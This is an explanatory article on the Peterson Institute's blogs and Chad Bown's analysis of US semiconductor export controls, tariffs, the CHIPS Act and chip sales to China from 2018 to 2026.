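# The Peterson Institute's blogs on chip export controls and the economic effects of AI

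## The institute, its two blogs and the chip supply chain

The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies trade, finance and the world economy. C. Fred Bergsten, a former US Treasury official, founded it in 1981. Its economists write books and research papers and comment on current policy in blog posts. One of them, Chad Bown, has followed the trade conflict between the United States and China since it began in 2018, including the US restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to Chinese companies. More recently, PIIE authors have also written about how artificial intelligence, which runs on such chips, affects growth and jobs.

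### Money and outlook

PIIE, a non-profit organisation, took in $14.8 million and spent $16.5 million in the year to June 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Peter G Peterson Institute For International Economics*. Contributions made up 79 percent of its income, and investment income and asset sales supplied nearly all the rest. The institute ran a deficit in each of the four years to June 2024, which it could afford because its net assets of $96 million would cover almost six years of spending.

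The filings give totals but not donors' names. PIIE publishes its own donor list, and the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* compares such lists across 50 American think tanks. The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank, and it campaigns against a militarised foreign policy. Its researchers scored each organisation on five yes-or-no questions, including whether it publishes a donor list and whether that list is free of anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more. They rated PIIE "partially transparent", the middle group, because it lists a handful of anonymous donors, two of them in its top bracket of $250,000 and above. Steven Weisman, a PIIE vice president, told them that very few donors ask for anonymity. The researchers tracked money from governments and military contractors, but the donors with the most at stake in PIIE's subject are companies that trade or build factories abroad.

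PIIE generally favours open trade. The World Economic Forum's *Peterson Institute for International Economics* gives the institute's mission as making globalisation more beneficial and sustainable. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes, describes PIIE as one of the few economics think tanks that the press considers nonpartisan and Congress considers neutral, though some of the directory's information came from the institute. In 2016 the financier Steven Rattner, writing in the *New York Times*, called PIIE's building the locker room of the free-trade cheering squad and argued that Americans who lose from trade deserved more help. Adam Posen, PIIE's president since 2013, replied that making a fetish of any one industry was immoral. PIIE's support for open trade is relevant to its work on chips because the US government defends its chip restrictions on national security grounds,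 and the usual economic case for open trade does not settle security questions.

### Posts, briefs and papers

PIIE's two blogs are *Trade and Investment Policy Watch* and *RealTime Economics*, also called *RealTime Economic Issues Watch*. Judging by their titles, the first covers trade and foreign investment, and the second covers the economy as a whole.

Posts on both blogs are short and appear quickly. President Trump announced tariffs on steel and aluminium on 1 March 2018, and Bown had posts about them on the trade blog on 5 and 7 March. Posts can also be updated, and Bown kept one timeline of the trade war up to date for almost seven years. PIIE's policy briefs and working papers are longer and take more time to appear. The website menu on Bown's *Bio* page lists them under longer writings, with books and journal articles, and lists blog posts under shorter writings, with newspaper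 columns. A policy brief makes a case to policymakers. A working paper presents research as part of a numbered series and may later be published in a journal. Bown's main study of the chip industry, which he wrote with Dan Wang of Yale Law School's China centre, appeared in both forms. IDEAS/RePEc's *Chad P. Bown*, a page in a database of economics papers, lists it as PIIE working paper 24-3 and as an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

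The institute's longer work draws on the posts. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, cite a chart from Bown's post of 20 October 2022 as evidence that the volume of US chip imports from China fell by roughly half. In that post, Bown asked whether the two countries were decoupling, meaning that their trade, investment or technology links were shrinking. Decoupling can be partial, with trade in some goods falling while total trade grows.

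This post appeared in *RealTime Economics*, although a post about US–China trade seems to fit better in the trade blog. *The updatables…*, a dated list of Bown's shorter writings, includes other posts whose subject is a poor guide to which blog published them. In January 2018 he used the trade blog to discuss a book on the future of work. In 2021 he wrote about vaccine supply for *RealTime Economics* in August and for the trade blog in October.

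From 2022 onwards, a post's date is a better guide than its subject to which blog it appeared in. Bown's last new post in *Trade and Investment Policy Watch* came out on 11 November 2021. All his PIIE blog posts since 8 February 2022 are in *RealTime Economics*, the latest being a post of 10 August 2026 on tariffs and companies' return to China. The old blog's trade war timeline was retired on 20 January 2025, and its successor runs in *RealTime Economics*. *Trade and Investment Policy Watch* therefore looks dormant, at least for Bown. It is less certain whether PIIE closed it, because a list of Bown's work doesn't show whether his colleagues posted there later.

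### Chad Bown

Bown, a trade economist, taught at Brandeis University for twelve years and worked at the World Bank until 2016. In 2010 and 2011 he was the senior economist for trade and investment at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He joined PIIE in April 2016, according to a witness biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

Bown went on leave on 29 January 2024 to become chief economist of the State Department under President Biden (Bown 2024, *Curriculum Vita*). The only entry for that year in his list of writings is a joke that he wrote nothing. His article with Wang came out that autumn, but it describes the chip industry and its politics as they stood at about the end of 2023. By 2025 he was publishing through PIIE again, and the biography on his website lists him as a senior fellow there. He has served in two US administrations and has also commented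 on US trade policy from outside government.

Bown also reaches people who do not read economics papers through *Trade Talks*, a podcast on the economics of trade policy that ran for 244 episodes between 2017 and 2025. He presented it with the economics journalist Soumaya Keynes for the first four years, and the two later wrote a book together, *How to Win a Trade War*. A November 2022 episode covered the US move to cut China off from advanced chips.

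### How an advanced chip is made

In the 1980s most chip companies did nearly everything in-house. Bown and Wang describe how the work has since been split among specialists in several countries. The graphics processors that run AI models are a good example.

The American company Nvidia designs such processors but does not make them. It is a "fabless" firm, meaning it has no chip factories, or "fabs". Designers lay out circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from Cadence and Synopsys in the United States and Siemens EDA in Germany. Many chip companies also license ready-made technology from Arm, a Japanese-owned British firm.

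The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which pioneered the business in 1987 and makes chips for Nvidia, among others. The foundry builds up the circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, using machines bought from abroad. Five companies dominate the supply of those machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the very fine patterns that the most advanced chips need. Another company, often in a country with lower wages, then cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and packages them for use in electronic devices.

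Some companies, including Intel and Samsung, still both design and manufacture chips. Many others do only one, because the two jobs need different kinds of spending. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more to build and equip, while a designer's main cost is research. By 2020, four of the ten largest chip companies by revenue were fabless. Trade rules also made this split easier. A 1997 agreement cut tariffs on many high-tech goods to zero, and the stronger patent protection that came with the World Trade Organization in 1995 made it safer for designers to give their plans to a factory that also served their rivals.

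As a result, chip factories moved to East Asia while much of the design stayed in the United States. The US share of world chip manufacturing capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to an estimated 12 percent in 2020. Bown and Wang report that TSMC in Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's chips below ten nanometres, the smallest and fastest kind, and Samsung in Korea made the other 8 percent. These figures come from a 2021 report by Varas and colleagues, so they predate the new plants that governments have since paid for. They also exclude the older types of chip that cars and kitchen appliances mostly need, which China produces in large quantities.

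Governments helped shape this geography through industrial policy, meaning action to change what a country produces or where it is produced. Taiwan's government put $100 million into TSMC's first foundry, and South Korea's gave Samsung cheap credit. The economic argument for such help rests partly on learning by doing. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, in which Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that the cost of each chip fell by 20 percent every time total output doubled. Three doublings roughly halve the cost (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so a latecomer is at a heavy disadvantage until it has built up volume, and a subsidy can support it until then.

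It is harder to say how much of the shift to Asia subsidies explain. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade group, estimated that running a fab cost 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap to foreign governments' support. The association's members stood to gain from American subsidies, and Bown and Wang caution that it is not impartial.

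They also recall that in 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement to limit its chip exports. The agreement steadied prices, as American chipmakers wanted, but the higher prices also made it profitable for Korean and Taiwanese firms to enter the market, which policymakers had not planned. Today's governments have aims beyond efficiency, such as spreading production across more countries and slowing China's technical progress, and they use more tools, including export controls.

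### Why a control can reach further than a tariff

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a listed product or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Controls can depend on the product and its destination country, or on the customer. For example, the US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and officials can refuse to grant one.

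A tariff, by contrast, is a tax on goods as they enter a country. A 25 percent US tariff raises the price of a $4 Chinese chip to $5 for an American buyer, who can pay the extra dollar or look elsewhere. The Chinese factory can still sell the chip at home or in Europe, where the tariff does not apply. If the US government instead refuses a licence for a machine the factory needs, and no other supplier has an equivalent, the factory cannot make the chips that depend on that machine for customers in any country, and offering more money does not help.

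The same logic applies to factories outside China. A foundry in Taiwan makes its chips on American machines, so the US government can restrict whom it supplies, even if the chips never enter the United States. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A few companies in the middle of the supply chain can therefore become a choke point for everyone downstream.

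Bown and Wang argue that US export controls would be ineffective if the United States acted alone, because companies elsewhere would supply the goods instead. To control chipmaking machines, Washington therefore needs the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, since companies in their countries make some of the equipment.

Controls also cost the country that imposes them, because a refused licence takes a sale away from a domestic company, whereas a tariff at least brings in revenue. The lost sales can be large. Bown and Wang calculate from company reports that China accounted for about 30 percent of chip sales at Intel, Broadcom and Nvidia, and for half or more at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. A customer who cannot buy also has a strong reason to find another supplier or build one, so a control that is very effective in its first years may become less effective later.

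## 2018 to 2021: tariffs, Huawei and the first chip controls

The Trump administration's first trade-war measure against Chinese chips was a 25 percent tariff, imposed in July 2018. It was part of the first of several rounds of tariffs, which together covered more than $350 billion of Chinese goods by September 2019. US officials accused China of making foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market, and of stealing more through espionage. China responded with tariffs on nearly $100 billion of American exports but spared integrated circuits and the machines that make them, which its factories needed.

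American chipmakers shared many of the complaints about China but opposed the tariff. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, contrasts this with the 1980s, when the industry demanded a trade fight with Japan.

### The quarrel with Japan

In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association petitioned the US government under Section 301, the trade law that the Trump administration later used against China. The association's members held little more than 10 percent of the Japanese chip market, and they accused Japanese firms of selling chips abroad too cheaply. Under an agreement reached in July 1986, Japanese firms limited their sales to the United States, and the Japanese government promised to deal with their cheap sales in other countries. A secret side letter acknowledged the American industry's expectation of 20 percent of the Japanese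 market within five years.

Progress was slow, so in April 1987 the Reagan administration put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. It kept more than half of them until 1991, when Japan neared the 20 percent target. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, although a change in customs codes between those years makes the comparison less reliable.

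By 2018 the United States had become a much smaller buyer of chips, as Bown's figures for shares of world semiconductor imports show:

| | 1995 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 5% |
| European Union | 15% | 6% |
| Japan | 8% | 3% |
| China | 1% | 23% |

The United States bought 5 percent of the world's chip imports, so its tariffs could not put much pressure on foreign chipmakers. American companies still led the world in chip sales, but they earned more than a fifth of their revenue from Chinese device makers and had many of their chips made in Asia. Keeping foreign chips out would have done little for them, and a trade dispute with China put their best customers at risk. The US government's remaining leverage was over the supply of American designs, software and machines, and it used that leverage against Huawei.

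### The case against Huawei

Huawei is a Chinese company that makes smartphones and telecoms equipment. In 2019 it had 27.5 percent of the world market for 5G base stations, the radio equipment of the newest mobile networks. Ericsson of Sweden had 30 percent and Nokia of Finland had 24.5 percent. No American company competed with them, so Washington had no domestic supplier to promote.

Western governments worried that Chinese law could compel Huawei to collect data that crossed its equipment and pass it to the state, and that flaws in the equipment might let in independent hackers. There was good evidence for the worry about flaws. A British oversight board reported in 2019 that it had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's capacity to fix its development processes. On spying, Bown cites only an allegation about the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia. But the worry about Chinese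 law does not depend on past spying, because the state could compel a company that had never spied before. The United States, Britain, Australia, France and Sweden all decided against Huawei equipment for their 5G networks.

A ban on Huawei equipment at home does not protect American data that crosses it in other countries, which is a reason to restrict the company's supplies as well. The State Department's *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* discusses the Huawei measures together with April 2020 rules on sales to military users, so officials were evidently concerned about more than phone networks.

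In January 2019 the Justice Department indicted Huawei for stealing technology, laundering money and helping Iran avoid sanctions. Huawei denied the charges. The indictment gave the government legal grounds for export controls. In May and August 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei and its affiliates to the Entity List. There were 114 affiliates, according to the legal news site JD Supra (2020).

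### One chip under two rules

Suppose an American firm designs a chip for base stations, TSMC makes it in Taiwan on American machines, and Huawei wants to buy it.

The 2019 listing required a licence for goods that left the United States for Huawei. A chip shipped from Taiwan to China never entered the United States, so the sale could go ahead. Huawei could also replace chips that did come from American factories. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported in July 2020 that a 5G network needs more than 50 critical kinds of chip, and that only three might run short if American supplies stopped. The association wanted its members to keep selling, but the government's explanation for its next step also supports the finding that Huawei could get around the listing. Commerce accused Huawei of "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the listing, according to JD Supra.

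Bown adds that the United States supplied just 5 percent of China's chip imports. Customs statistics record where a chip was shipped from, so the chip in the example counts as Taiwanese. The 5 percent figure therefore shows how little a rule on shipments from the United States could stop, but it understates how much China depended on American designs.

The department closed the gap in May and August 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule. The first extension, published in the Federal Register as *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), was aimed mainly at chips designed by Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon. The August extension also covered chips designed by other companies, including the one in the example. TSMC makes that chip on American machines, so it now needs a US licence to sell the chip to Huawei. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that officials review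 licence applications with a presumption of denial.

The rule was based on the expectation that foundries would give up one large customer to keep their American tools. To keep Huawei's orders, TSMC would have had to equip its factories without them. Three American companies each have more than half of world sales of a type of machine that every fab needs: Applied Materials for depositing thin layers on the wafer, Lam Research for etching it, and KLA for checking the process.

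It did not take full effect at once. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's alert *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* (2020) says that chips already in production on 15 May were exempt, so Huawei could still take delivery of some orders. In November 2020 Huawei announced the sale of part of its smartphone business, which Bown reads as a tacit admission that the controls had some effect. Phones were not the main security concern, but they could matter indirectly if their profits covered losses on network equipment. Bown leaves open whether that justified restricting the whole company. Eight months later he still thought it too early to say whether the controls had hurt Huawei's 5G sales enough to protect the United States.

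In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC, China's leading foundry, which the city of Shanghai had helped to finance in 2000, to the Entity List. This extended the policy beyond Huawei, because companies now needed a licence to supply SMIC with American machines, software and designs, no matter who bought its chips.

Bown suggests that the United States could instead have let its companies sell China all but the most sophisticated chips while withholding the machines and design software. American firms would have kept the revenue that pays for their research, and Chinese factories would have struggled to make the most advanced chips. He asks whether such a policy could have lasted in a continuing conflict but does not answer.

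### When a control is the best tool

*Export Controls* (Bown 2020), an article in the *Duke Journal of Comparative and International Law*, sets out the general argument. An earlier version came out on 10 May 2020, five days before Commerce announced the rule on foreign-made chips, and described the choice that such a rule would force on TSMC.

Bown first considers a machine that is harmless at home but dangerous once it is sold abroad. The buyer and seller ignore the danger, as a polluting factory ignores the harm to its neighbours, so they trade too many machines. An export limit directly targets the sales that cause the harm, which makes it what economists call the first-best policy. If the danger is great enough, the best limit is a complete ban.

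He then considers the same ban without the danger. The United States is a large supplier, so when it withholds machines, their price falls at home and rises abroad. American chipmakers gain from cheaper equipment, but American toolmakers lose more than the chipmakers gain. A government that cares more about chipmakers might impose the ban anyway. Learning by doing strengthens that incentive, because American chipmakers would produce more and lower their unit costs, while TSMC's costs would rise. Allies would bear part of the losses.

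Allies may be unable to tell the two cases apart, since the intelligence that would prove a threat is often secret. The Trump administration had also given them reason for doubt. In 2018 it imposed "national security" tariffs on steel and aluminium that came mostly from friendly countries. It also cut off ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, that year for breaking a sanctions settlement, but the president reversed the decision during trade talks with Beijing.

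Distrust matters because controls depend on other supplier countries cooperating, and not only for chipmaking machines. If General Electric had to stop selling jet engines to China, Rolls-Royce could take the orders. During the Cold War the United States and its allies agreed on controls through a committee called COCOM, and even then a Japanese and a Norwegian company helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarine propellers. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members by 2020, but it was set up to keep weapons technology from rogue states, so Washington had to persuade each supplier country separately to adopt controls aimed at China.

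Congress recognised the problem in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Bown writes that the law indicates the government should drop a new control if other countries have not adopted it within three years. The clause he quotes is weaker because it lets the head of the agency decide whether to keep the control.

The other weakness is that a long control list leaves officials less time to review each licence and catch smugglers. "If everything is about national security, nothing is about national security," Bown writes. He declines to judge which technologies are dangerous, so his paper can explain when a control works but not whether the Huawei controls were worthwhile.

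The loss to American firms was hard to measure in 2020. A study for the Semiconductor Industry Association put the possible loss at tens of billions of dollars a year, but it assumed that many foreign companies would choose China over American suppliers. SEMI, the toolmakers' association, reported in August 2020 that the May rule had already cost $17 million in sales to firms unconnected with Huawei. That is less than the price of one advanced lithography machine, and SEMI was more worried that customers would come to see American technology as unreliable and redesign their products to avoid it.

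On 28 September 2020, Bown published a post on *Trade and Investment Policy Watch* titled "How Trump's Export Curbs on Semiconductors and Equipment Hurt the US Technology Sector". This account of the post relies only on his article on the trade war, which cites it and says that the section on Huawei borrows heavily from it. His PIIE colleague Martin Chorzempa had raised a similar concern on the blog in January 2019, in a post that Bown also cites. Chorzempa warned in the title that the administration's rush to curb technology leakage was "in Danger of Backfiring".

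### The shortage of 2021

By May 2021 buyers were waiting 18 weeks for chips, four weeks longer than at the previous peak, and car plants stood idle. In *The Missing Chips*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Bown (2021) calls the shift in US trade policy one of the biggest causes of the shortage and says COVID-19 was only partly to blame. He reports that in 2020 the United States bought half as many chips from China as before the trade war, and that imports from elsewhere did not fill the gap. Chinese companies were also hoarding chips because they feared further controls.

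The pandemic fits the timing of the shortage better. Carmakers cut their chip orders in early 2020, and when they wanted chips again, the factories were busy making them for the electronics that people used to work at home. The shortage began before February 2021, when a winter storm in Texas cut power to plants belonging to Samsung, Infineon and NXP, so the storm cannot have started it, though it can explain why it got worse. The defence think tank CNAS (2022) describes a Commerce Department survey of 150 companies, which found that typical stocks of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply before the pandemic to less than five. The survey does not show how much each cause contributed to the shortage.

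The tariff is a weak explanation for a worldwide shortage, because it applied only at the American border and car plants in Germany stopped too. It may still have left American buyers worse off than others. Imports halved after the tariff, but other things changed as well. Imports from other countries did not make up the difference, so simple rerouting is unlikely to explain the drop, but carmakers' cancelled orders would also have reduced imports from everywhere. To isolate the tariff's effect, a researcher would have to compare the taxed chips with similar untaxed ones.

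Hoarding could have mattered more, because China is a large buyer. If Chinese companies had imported a tenth more chips than they needed, the excess would have been about 2 percent of the chips traded worldwide. Bown's evidence for hoarding comes from the Phase One agreement of February 2020, in which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Through October, its purchases of chips and chipmaking machines were higher, relative to their estimated targets, than its purchases of the other goods in the deal. He infers that buyers were stockpiling, because buying to comply with the deal should have raised the other purchases too. The inference is reasonable, but China also assembles much of the world's electronics, and the work-from-home boom would have raised its chip imports as well. Customs totals don't show how many of the imported chips stayed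 in warehouses, or whether buyers were hoarding the older chips that carmakers lacked.

Bown and Wang later gave the pandemic more weight. They write that it clearly caused much of the shortage, and that tariffs and hoarding explain some of the shortage in the United States. For the claim about tariffs and hoarding, they cite only Bown's work from 2021. They also point out that the Texas storm hit a cluster of plants inside the United States, so moving production home would not by itself remove the risk.

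In 2021, Bown proposed that the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe agree on tighter limits for fewer technologies. He also favoured common standards that would let phone companies mix 5G equipment from different makers, so that no supplier, including Huawei, could dominate. He expected China to retaliate and chip companies in the allied countries to lose sales there, so he proposed a jointly funded research consortium to reduce the harm.

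## 2022 to 2026: the CHIPS Act, wider controls and their partial reversal

Bown's October 2022 post is titled "Four Years into the Trade War, Are the US and China Decoupling?" The findings given here come from two works that cite the post, the op-ed *US-China trade decoupling seems all but assured* on the South African news site Daily Maverick and the 2024 article by Bown and Wang.

Bown compared goods that the United States had taxed with goods it had not. US imports of Chinese products under the 25 percent tariff were 22 percent below their level before the trade war. Imports of the same products from other countries were up 34 percent, so Americans had largely switched suppliers. Chips were among the products whose imports from China fell most, with their volume roughly halving.

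Imports of untaxed Chinese goods rose by 50 percent over the four years. These goods included laptops, phones, game consoles and toys, which people stuck at home bought in large numbers during the pandemic. The tariff therefore explains only part of the gap between imports of taxed and untaxed goods.

Decoupling was therefore partial. China's share of US goods imports fell from 22 to 18 percent while imports from the rest of the world grew by 38 percent. These figures imply that the United States was still buying about 7 percent more from China than before the trade war. In 2023, the South China Morning Post reported on a PIIE follow-up that found China was also moving some of its purchases away from the United States. Each government feared that the other would cut off trade in the name of security.

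### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The tariffs gave American buyers a reason to leave Chinese suppliers, but not to choose American factories over Malaysian ones. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provides $39 billion over five years for building, expanding and equipping chip factories in the United States, and $13 billion for research and training. Companies can also claim a tax credit worth 25 percent of what they invest in making chips or chipmaking machines.

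A grant covers only a small part of the cost of a leading-edge factory. The law caps grants at $3 billion per project unless the president certifies to Congress that a project needs more. That cap is 15 percent of the cost of a $20 billion factory. If all the spending qualified for the tax credit, the credit would add $5 billion, and the company would have to find the other $12 billion. In 2021 TSMC alone announced plans to spend $100 billion over three years.

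The money came with conditions. The Commerce Department expected recipients to offer their workers good childcare and to share windfall profits with taxpayers. It also barred them from using the money in ways that would directly or indirectly benefit China, which limited what they could do there. This restriction mattered most to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, the foreign companies that Washington most wanted to attract, because each already had a multibillion-dollar plant in China.

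Two smaller provisions in the law address weaknesses in the supply chain. Congress set aside $2 billion for legacy chips, the older types that carmakers were short of in 2021. These chips earn little profit, and subsidised Chinese factories make so many that American plants cannot compete without subsidies. The law also allows up to $500 million for testing and packaging plants abroad, because that work needs too much labour to move easily to the United States. By 2023 the State Department was exploring partnerships with Panama, Costa Rica and Vietnam.

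Commerce had to create an office to run the programme and did not make its first award until December 2023, when it chose BAE Systems for $35 million to make chips used in F-35 fighter jets. By then nearly 600 applicants had expressed interest. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron had announced American plants before any grants went out, and some before the law passed, though they said they expected federal money. This makes the law's effect hard to measure, since a company that would have built anyway has an interest in saying it needed the subsidy.

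Bown and Wang also link the subsidies to the trade conflict. In March 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association published a study it had commissioned on the cost of decoupling. The study estimated that the US government would have to replace $49 billion of revenue if Chinese device makers stopped buying American chips. The CHIPS Act's $52 billion is close to that sum, though this doesn't prove that Congress took its figure from the industry. Chipmakers were already presenting subsidies as compensation for lost Chinese sales.

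### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced chips, and of the machines for making them, to China as a whole. Earlier controls had targeted individual companies such as Huawei and SMIC. Under the new rules, Chinese factories that made only older types of chip could still buy equipment.

Three weeks earlier, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) had argued against going further. It said that limits on older machines would hurt American toolmakers without doing much to stop Chinese companies from innovating, and that the United States would do better to advance its own technology. Commerce's exemption for older factories met part of that objection.

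Nvidia and Intel soon designed chips for Chinese customers that stayed within the new rules' technical limits but were still useful for AI. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. Commerce tightened the rules that October, partly in reaction to the redesigned chips and perhaps also to SMIC's success.

The controls on chipmaking machines needed Dutch and Japanese support, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could otherwise have taken the American toolmakers' orders. Both governments adopted similar restrictions in 2023, months after the United States. As a result, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC could no longer count on new equipment for their plants in China. Taiwan and South Korea both passed tax breaks in early 2023 to encourage their chipmakers to invest at home.

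### Four warnings

Bown and Wang accept that the controls made it harder for China to catch up, and they consider it plausible that Chinese chipmakers will fail to grow much. They also describe several ways the policy could backfire.

The first is substitution. Chinese companies that used to buy American chips now have a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, which gives those suppliers revenue and practice. The 1986 agreement with Japan had a similar side effect, making room for Korean and Taiwanese firms.

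China could also come to dominate legacy chips. Chinese firms that could not buy the best machines were investing heavily in older technology. If demand for electric cars and household electronics grows faster than demand for phones and data servers, these firms could outcompete their rivals on volume. The United States would then depend on China for chips used in every car.

China had already begun to retaliate when Bown and Wang wrote. In May 2023 it barred companies in important infrastructure projects from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix stood to gain those orders, which gave their country a reason to resist American policy. After the Dutch government announced its restrictions in June, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. China produced 98 percent of the world's gallium in 2022.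 In August it withheld approval for Intel to buy the Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor, which ended the deal.

The last warning concerns subsidies more than controls. Japan, Germany, France, Israel and others were also paying for chip factories, and nobody was coordinating these plans with China. If the factories make more chips than the world wants, governments may have to cover losses or return to the anti-dumping tariffs of the 1980s and 1990s. Even without a glut, spreading production over more countries loses some of the benefits of clustering, because plants are smaller and suppliers are scattered.

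### Washington sells and Beijing hesitates

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, follows the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. The Commerce Department blocked its sale to China in April 2025, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion, and allowed it again in July. By then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip.

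The next chip on offer was the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but less so than Nvidia's best. The rule that opened the way for it is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce office that runs export controls. Since 15 January 2026, officials have judged applications to sell such chips to China case by case, where they had previously presumed that they would refuse. The seller must certify that:

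- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what American users have received;
- the buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples before export.

The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first enter the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff on them. CNAS (2026) calls this effectively an export fee. Unlike an ordinary export control, the arrangement earns the US government money on each chip it allows to be exported.

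CNAS calculated that the cap would allow China almost 900,000 chips of this class. A Commerce official told a House committee on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and Brookings found the same in mid-May. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). China approved them one by one, and each company had to keep most of the chips it was allowed to buy outside the mainland.

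Nvidia's sales to China then rose, reaching $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had ended but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Most of them were probably not part of the $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 a chip if it covered all 600,000, far below what an H200 costs.

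Brookings suggests several reasons for Beijing's reluctance. Chinese officials may accept weaker AI models for a few years to build up a domestic chip industry, much as they kept Visa and Mastercard out while a Chinese payment network developed. They had also learned from the H20 episode that Washington could withdraw a chip once Chinese developers depended on it. Brookings infers these motives from Chinese conduct, but Trump also said after meeting Xi Jinping that China wanted to develop its own chips.

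The 2026 policy resembles the alternative Bown raised in 2020, which was to sell China most chips but not the machines to make them. China's response to the H200 does not show whether that policy could have lasted if Washington had adopted it in 2020, because by 2026 Chinese buyers had experienced six more years of changing American rules.

### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can also use an American chip without importing it, by renting time on a computer in Singapore or Malaysia. A new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

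The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains how it works. A supplier now needs a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a score based on how many calculations a chip does each second and how precise they are. The January rule covers chips that score below 21,000, so roughly 570 chips near that limit would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting the work between sites.

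Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The government also extended licence requirements to chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Within one year, the government made it easier to ship chips to China and harder for Chinese companies to use them elsewhere.

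### Whether the controls work

CNAS opposed the H200 sales because it sees access to chips as the main American advantage in AI. It notes that Chinese AI companies themselves name the chip shortage as the critical limit on their progress. Brookings considers the controls a failure, but it also credits them with the gap of several months between Chinese and American models. Both think the controls have slowed China down, but they disagree about how valuable the delay is.

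Brookings argues that a few months matter little to most businesses, which care more about price and how well a model fits their work. Meanwhile American companies lose their place in a very large market. Charles Wessner of CSIS, another Washington think tank, takes a position between the two in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026). He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and he would combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

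Whether export controls are worth the lost sales depends partly on how soon AI becomes far more powerful. Delaying China briefly could justify permanently losing customers if the next few years are decisive. But if progress takes decades, China has time to build its own supply, and the United States will have given up the sales for little. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better ones, as central to the debate. A lead of a few months would be most valuable if such improvement occurs, because the country ahead could use its better models to extend its lead. Rhodium expects US policy to settle somewhere between bargaining with China and strict enforcement.

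The use of foreign data centres is evidence that Chinese chips are not yet good or plentiful enough, since a company with enough good chips at home would have less reason to rent abroad. Brookings replies that the reported amounts are small and that domestic chips can now do the work. DeepSeek, for example, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. The November rule will test this claim if the government enforces it. Scissors and Wong (2026) doubt that the administration wants to enforce it. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, they accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

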